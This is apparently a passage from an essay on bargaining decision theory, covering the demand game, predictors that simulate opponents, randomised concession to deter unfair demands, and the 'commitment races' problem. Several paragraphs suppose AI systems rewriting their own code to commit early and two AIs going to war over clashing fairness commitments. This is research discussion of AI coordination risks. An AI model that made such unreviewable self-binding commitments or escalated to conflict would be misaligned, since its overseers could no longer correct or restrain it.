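B can keep the $7 if it simulates A but uses the result only when A has written 5 or less. This is the same as holding out for 5, but it takes more self-control than staying ignorant, because B now knows for certain that writing 1 would earn it a dollar. If B reconsiders at that point, it will give way, and if A knows that B will reconsider, A will write 9.

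Ignorance also has a weakness, because B can learn what A will do without simulating A. B may be able to deduce that an opponent who has heard of B's powers will write 9. If B adjusts to that deduction, it gives way just as it would have after a simulation.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) could resist each other's influence by not simulating each other until they had committed themselves. Four days after publishing it, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might serve the more modest purpose of preventing disaster when both sides have committed themselves to demands that overlap a little.

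### Giving way some of the time

B can take a middle course between always giving way and never doing so. The idea comes from *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his example, two players who can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One player insists on defecting in one round while the other cooperates in all four, which would give the first 14 and the second 9.

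The second player would rather have 9 than 8, but Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse. If it were known to accept such bargains, nobody who could read its code would offer it anything better.

But a player who accepts only an even split will fail to reach a deal with someone who honestly disagrees about what is fair. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under the fair one. Suppose you think 12 each is fair, but the other player thinks it should get 13 and you should get 11. Yudkowsky suggests that you could accept a bargain that gives you 10 and the other player 11. The other player then gets less than the 12 it would have had under your idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by adopting a more self-serving one.

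In the demand game, B can't offer a slightly smaller bargain to an A who has written 9. Either A gets the $9 or the bargain fails. B can produce the same effect on average by giving way at random. If B regards an even split as fair, it should give way to a demand of m, for any m above 5, with a probability just under 5/m:

| A writes | B gives way with probability just under | A expects just under | B expects just under |
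|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 |
| 7 | 5/7 | $5 | $2.14 |
| 8 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 |
| 9 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 |

A is certain to get $5 by writing 5, so A gains nothing on average by asking for more. Yudkowsky has described the same policy for the ultimatum game, where he would accept a demand for $6 with probability slightly less than 5/6.

Suppose that when A writes 9, B gives way 55 per cent of the time. Against an A who will write 9 whatever B does, B expects 55 cents, compared with a dollar for always giving way and nothing for always refusing. Always refusing earns more than always giving way only if more than a fifth of B's opponents respond by writing 5. The 55 per cent policy earns more if just over a tenth do.

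The policy works only if A can't foresee B's random choices. If A could, it would write 9 whenever B was going to accept 9, and 5 otherwise.

B also needs to know what A wants. If A needs $9 for a train ticket and has no use for a smaller amount, a 55 per cent chance of $9 is far better for A than a certain $5. B would have to give way much less often to discourage this A from demanding $9. If no smaller demand would get A anything it values, even a tiny chance of success won't discourage it. A had the same problem earlier, when it didn't know about B's bus fare.

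Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of the fair split instead of deriving one, and then considers how to use it. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes his proposal by giving each player a set of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. These sets can differ between players, but someone still has to choose them.

### What A now has to know

All the versions of B in the table below predict A perfectly and differ only in how they respond to their predictions. The second column shows A's best demand if A knows the policy, and the last shows what B earns if A writes 9 regardless of the policy.

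| B's policy | A's best demand | A gets | B gets | B gets from a stubborn 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make the best reply | 9 | $9 | $1 | $1 |
| Give way to a 9 with probability 0.55, and to other high demands in proportion | 5 | $5 | $5 | $0.55 on average |
| Hold out for 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| Hold out for 9 | 1 | $1 | $9 | $0 |

B's accuracy is the same in every row, so A can't determine the best demand from it. In its original deduction, A assumed that B makes its best reply to whatever it predicts, which is false in the last three rows. If A learns B's policy, it can still work out B's response to each number, although in the second row it gets a set of probabilities.

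A will often be unsure which kind of B it faces. Suppose A thinks there is a probability g that B always gives way, and that otherwise B holds out for 5. Writing 9 is then worth 9g on average, so A should write 9 only if g is greater than 5/9.

A should be much bolder if the alternative to a B that always gives way is a B that gives way 55 per cent of the time. Writing 9 against the second B is worth $4.95 on average, only five cents less than writing 5, so A does better to write 9 if there is even a 1.3 per cent chance that B always gives way. Giving way with a probability just under 5/9 is therefore a very weak deterrent unless A is almost certain of B's policy.

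B can discourage A from asking for 9 by giving way less often. If B gives way only a third of the time, writing 9 against it earns an average of $3, and A gains by asking for 9 only if g is greater than 1/3. But B then averages only 33 cents against stubborn opponents. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the comments on his post, saying that if a few people in a population accept exploitative bargains, the others must penalise unfair demands steeply enough to make up for them.

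A could learn B's policy by watching B play against people who write 9. If B gave way 55 per cent of the time, it would do so ten times in a row only about once in 400 tries, so ten concessions out of ten would be good evidence that B always gives way. If no one has written 9 before, A would have to rely on B's code or on what B says it will do. A would have little reason to trust what B says, because B would like A to think that it refuses even if it always gives way.

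Some form of binding commitment could help a predictor refuse to give way. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that decentralised cryptographic systems can support commitments between programs but bring new security and integrity risks. It also describes the robustness of agreements between programs that can read each other's code as an unresolved problem.

### Telling a strategic demand from a stubborn one

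Ideally, B would give way to a rock, which can't respond to B's policy, but not to an A who wrote 9 only because B gives way. B can't tell which of these it is facing just from a simulation that returns a 9.

B could learn more by running A again under different conditions, for example by telling the simulated A that its opponent can't predict anything. If the simulated A then writes 5, its real 9 was a response to B's ability to predict. But this doesn't show that refusing will help. The human who relies on a rumour would look like a reasoner in this test, yet would still write 9 against a B that refuses. B also needs to run A with an accurate account of B's policy and see whether the number changes. If it doesn't, refusing can't earn B anything in this game, although it might improve B's reputation for later ones.

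Even this pair of tests would not identify every strategic demand. Suppose a teacher hears that B gives way to rocks and trains a class to write 9 without thinking. The pupils write 9 in every simulation, so they look like rocks, but the teacher trained them only because B gives way to rocks. To detect this, B would have to investigate how its opponents became stubborn. If it investigates only what they do now, it will attract more of them.

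*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a game in which players who can see each other's strategies decide whether to share with each other or take. In the paper's terms, a strategy is exploited if it shares with an opponent that takes from it, and it is a "first-order deterrent" if it takes from every opponent that would exploit it. An unconditional taker profits only from players that still share with it, so it earns the lowest score among first-order deterrents. If B exempts rocks from its refusals, it is not a first-order deterrent, because a rock that asks for 9 still gets it.

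The paper also distinguishes strategies that react to parts of an opponent's code that don't affect the opponent's behaviour, such as a label. If B gave way to any program labelled as a rock, programmers could make B give way just by adding the label.

Under the 55 per cent policy, B doesn't need to tell opponents apart because it treats them all the same way. B loses 45 cents on average whenever it meets someone who would have written 9 anyway, but nobody can gain by becoming such a person.

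### Races to commit first

If B can gain by fixing a policy before it learns A's number, A can gain by fixing its number before it learns B's policy. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this can push both players to commit too soon.

His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in and not retaliate. They are also cowards, because they adapt to threats that others have already made credible. So if two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

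Which agent moves "first" here depends on how much each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. In the demand game, B gives way if it has already learned A's number and adjusts to it while A has learned nothing about B's number, whether B writes its number a week before A or a week after. This is why the less capable player can win. According to Kokotajlo, becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents of this kind have a strong incentive to become updateless early.

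If both players commit without knowing about each other's commitments, those commitments may conflict, even if neither player is greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying, but one defines bullying as any demand above the Nash bargaining solution and the other as any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and end up at war.

The two solutions differ in a version of the demand game where players write amounts in cents and B can take away at most $6. The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains, so each gets $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is $10 for A and $6 for B, so A gets $6.25 and B gets $3.75. If A insists on at least its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B insists on at least its Nash share, they write $6.25 and $5. These demands add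 up to $11.25, so neither player gets anything.

Stuart Armstrong suggested a way of limiting such losses in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Each player claims only what the other player thinks it deserves. Here A would write $5 and B $3.75, leaving only $1.25 unclaimed. One objection was that a player's own payoff no longer depends on how much it thinks the other deserves. It could therefore set the other's share very low without reducing its own payoff, out of spite or to extract a concession. Yudkowsky's rule discourages this by reducing a player's own payoff if its idea of fairness is lopsided.

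Yudkowsky doubted that sensible agents would enter commitment races. In his reply to Kokotajlo, he argued that if a player gives way with the right probability, the other player gains nothing by committing first. A critic answered that this assumes the other player will adapt. That player might instead have resolved to punish anyone who considers an even split fair, hoping to make them adapt. Yudkowsky would refuse such a player too, but refusing costs him money. The critic also saw no reason to expect every capable agent to settle on the same idea of fairness.

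Wei Dai was also less confident than Yudkowsky. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without making much progress, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need.

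In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes his claims as strong, vague and weakly held, and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. He answers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee a bad commitment by saying that they are under pressure to commit before they have thought about it. He also thinks that machines may find it easier than people do to make commitments, since machines could alter their own code.

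*Open-minded updatelessness* is about agents that commit themselves before they have thought of all the possibilities. For example, B might resolve to hold out for 9 without having considered that A could be a rock. The post warns that early artificial intelligences might rush into a form of updatelessness that deals badly with possibilities they discover later.

If agents can't agree on what is fair, they may at least be able to make their failures less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how a game is played that leaves nobody worse off, however the original game would have turned out. For example, A and B might agree to get 50 cents each if their numbers sum to more than 10. This can't leave either of them worse off if both write the numbers they would have written anyway.

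But the arrangement also makes a high demand less risky. If B still gave way to a 9 with probability 0.55, A would now expect about $5.18 from writing 9, more than the $5 from an even split. To deter this, B would have to lower the probability to just under 0.53. B would still expect about 76 cents if A wrote 9 anyway, up from 55 or 56 cents without the arrangement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies how players can achieve safe Pareto improvements through commitments that others can verify only after the game.

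### Whether the test is fair

One could also deny that B's poor result counts against B's decision theory. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, no algorithm does well in every decision problem, because someone could invent a problem that punishes every agent except those who choose options in alphabetical order. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, not to how the agent reaches that choice.

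Chris_Leong asked in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* whether that defence still holds when the agent can simulate the predictor. He doubted it, because a weak predictor can only follow algorithms up to a certain complexity, so how the agent reasons affects the result.

Dai replied that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he gave the demand game as an example of the bargaining that "agent simulates predictor" was meant to capture. (He also believed he was the first to propose the game as a difficulty for UDT, although it is in Slepnev's list.) Leong answered that real problems can be unfair too. In some games, the other players have a reason to get rid of a player who becomes too rational.

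Leong also suspected that an agent could do well in such problems only by doing badly in others. Dai disagreed, arguing that if one theory does well in these problems and another in the rest, an agent could combine them by working out which kind of problem it faces and applying the right theory. This is plausible, but the agent would have to recognise the problem before computing the fact it needs to ignore, and the other player would have to be able to foresee the result. Dai thought his own attempt, UDT2, did better than its predecessor but was less elegant than he had hoped.

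In the replies to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, one participant imagined a long series of such problems in which the predictor learns from the earlier ones. The predictor would eventually learn the agent's policy, whatever code produced it, so the problem would be fair. Another participant had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, none of which included "agent simulates predictor". That participant had not managed to define any such class for ordinary programs without halting oracles, and called this an open question.

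In the demand game, whether B's loss is a fair criticism of its policy depends on what A responds to. If A reads B's code and writes 9 because B gives way, the criticism is fair, because B could have done better with a different policy. If A writes 9 against any opponent with a reputation for fast computing, B loses because of that reputation, and no policy could have earned it more than a dollar. A would also have written 9 against an alphabetical chooser with the same reputation.
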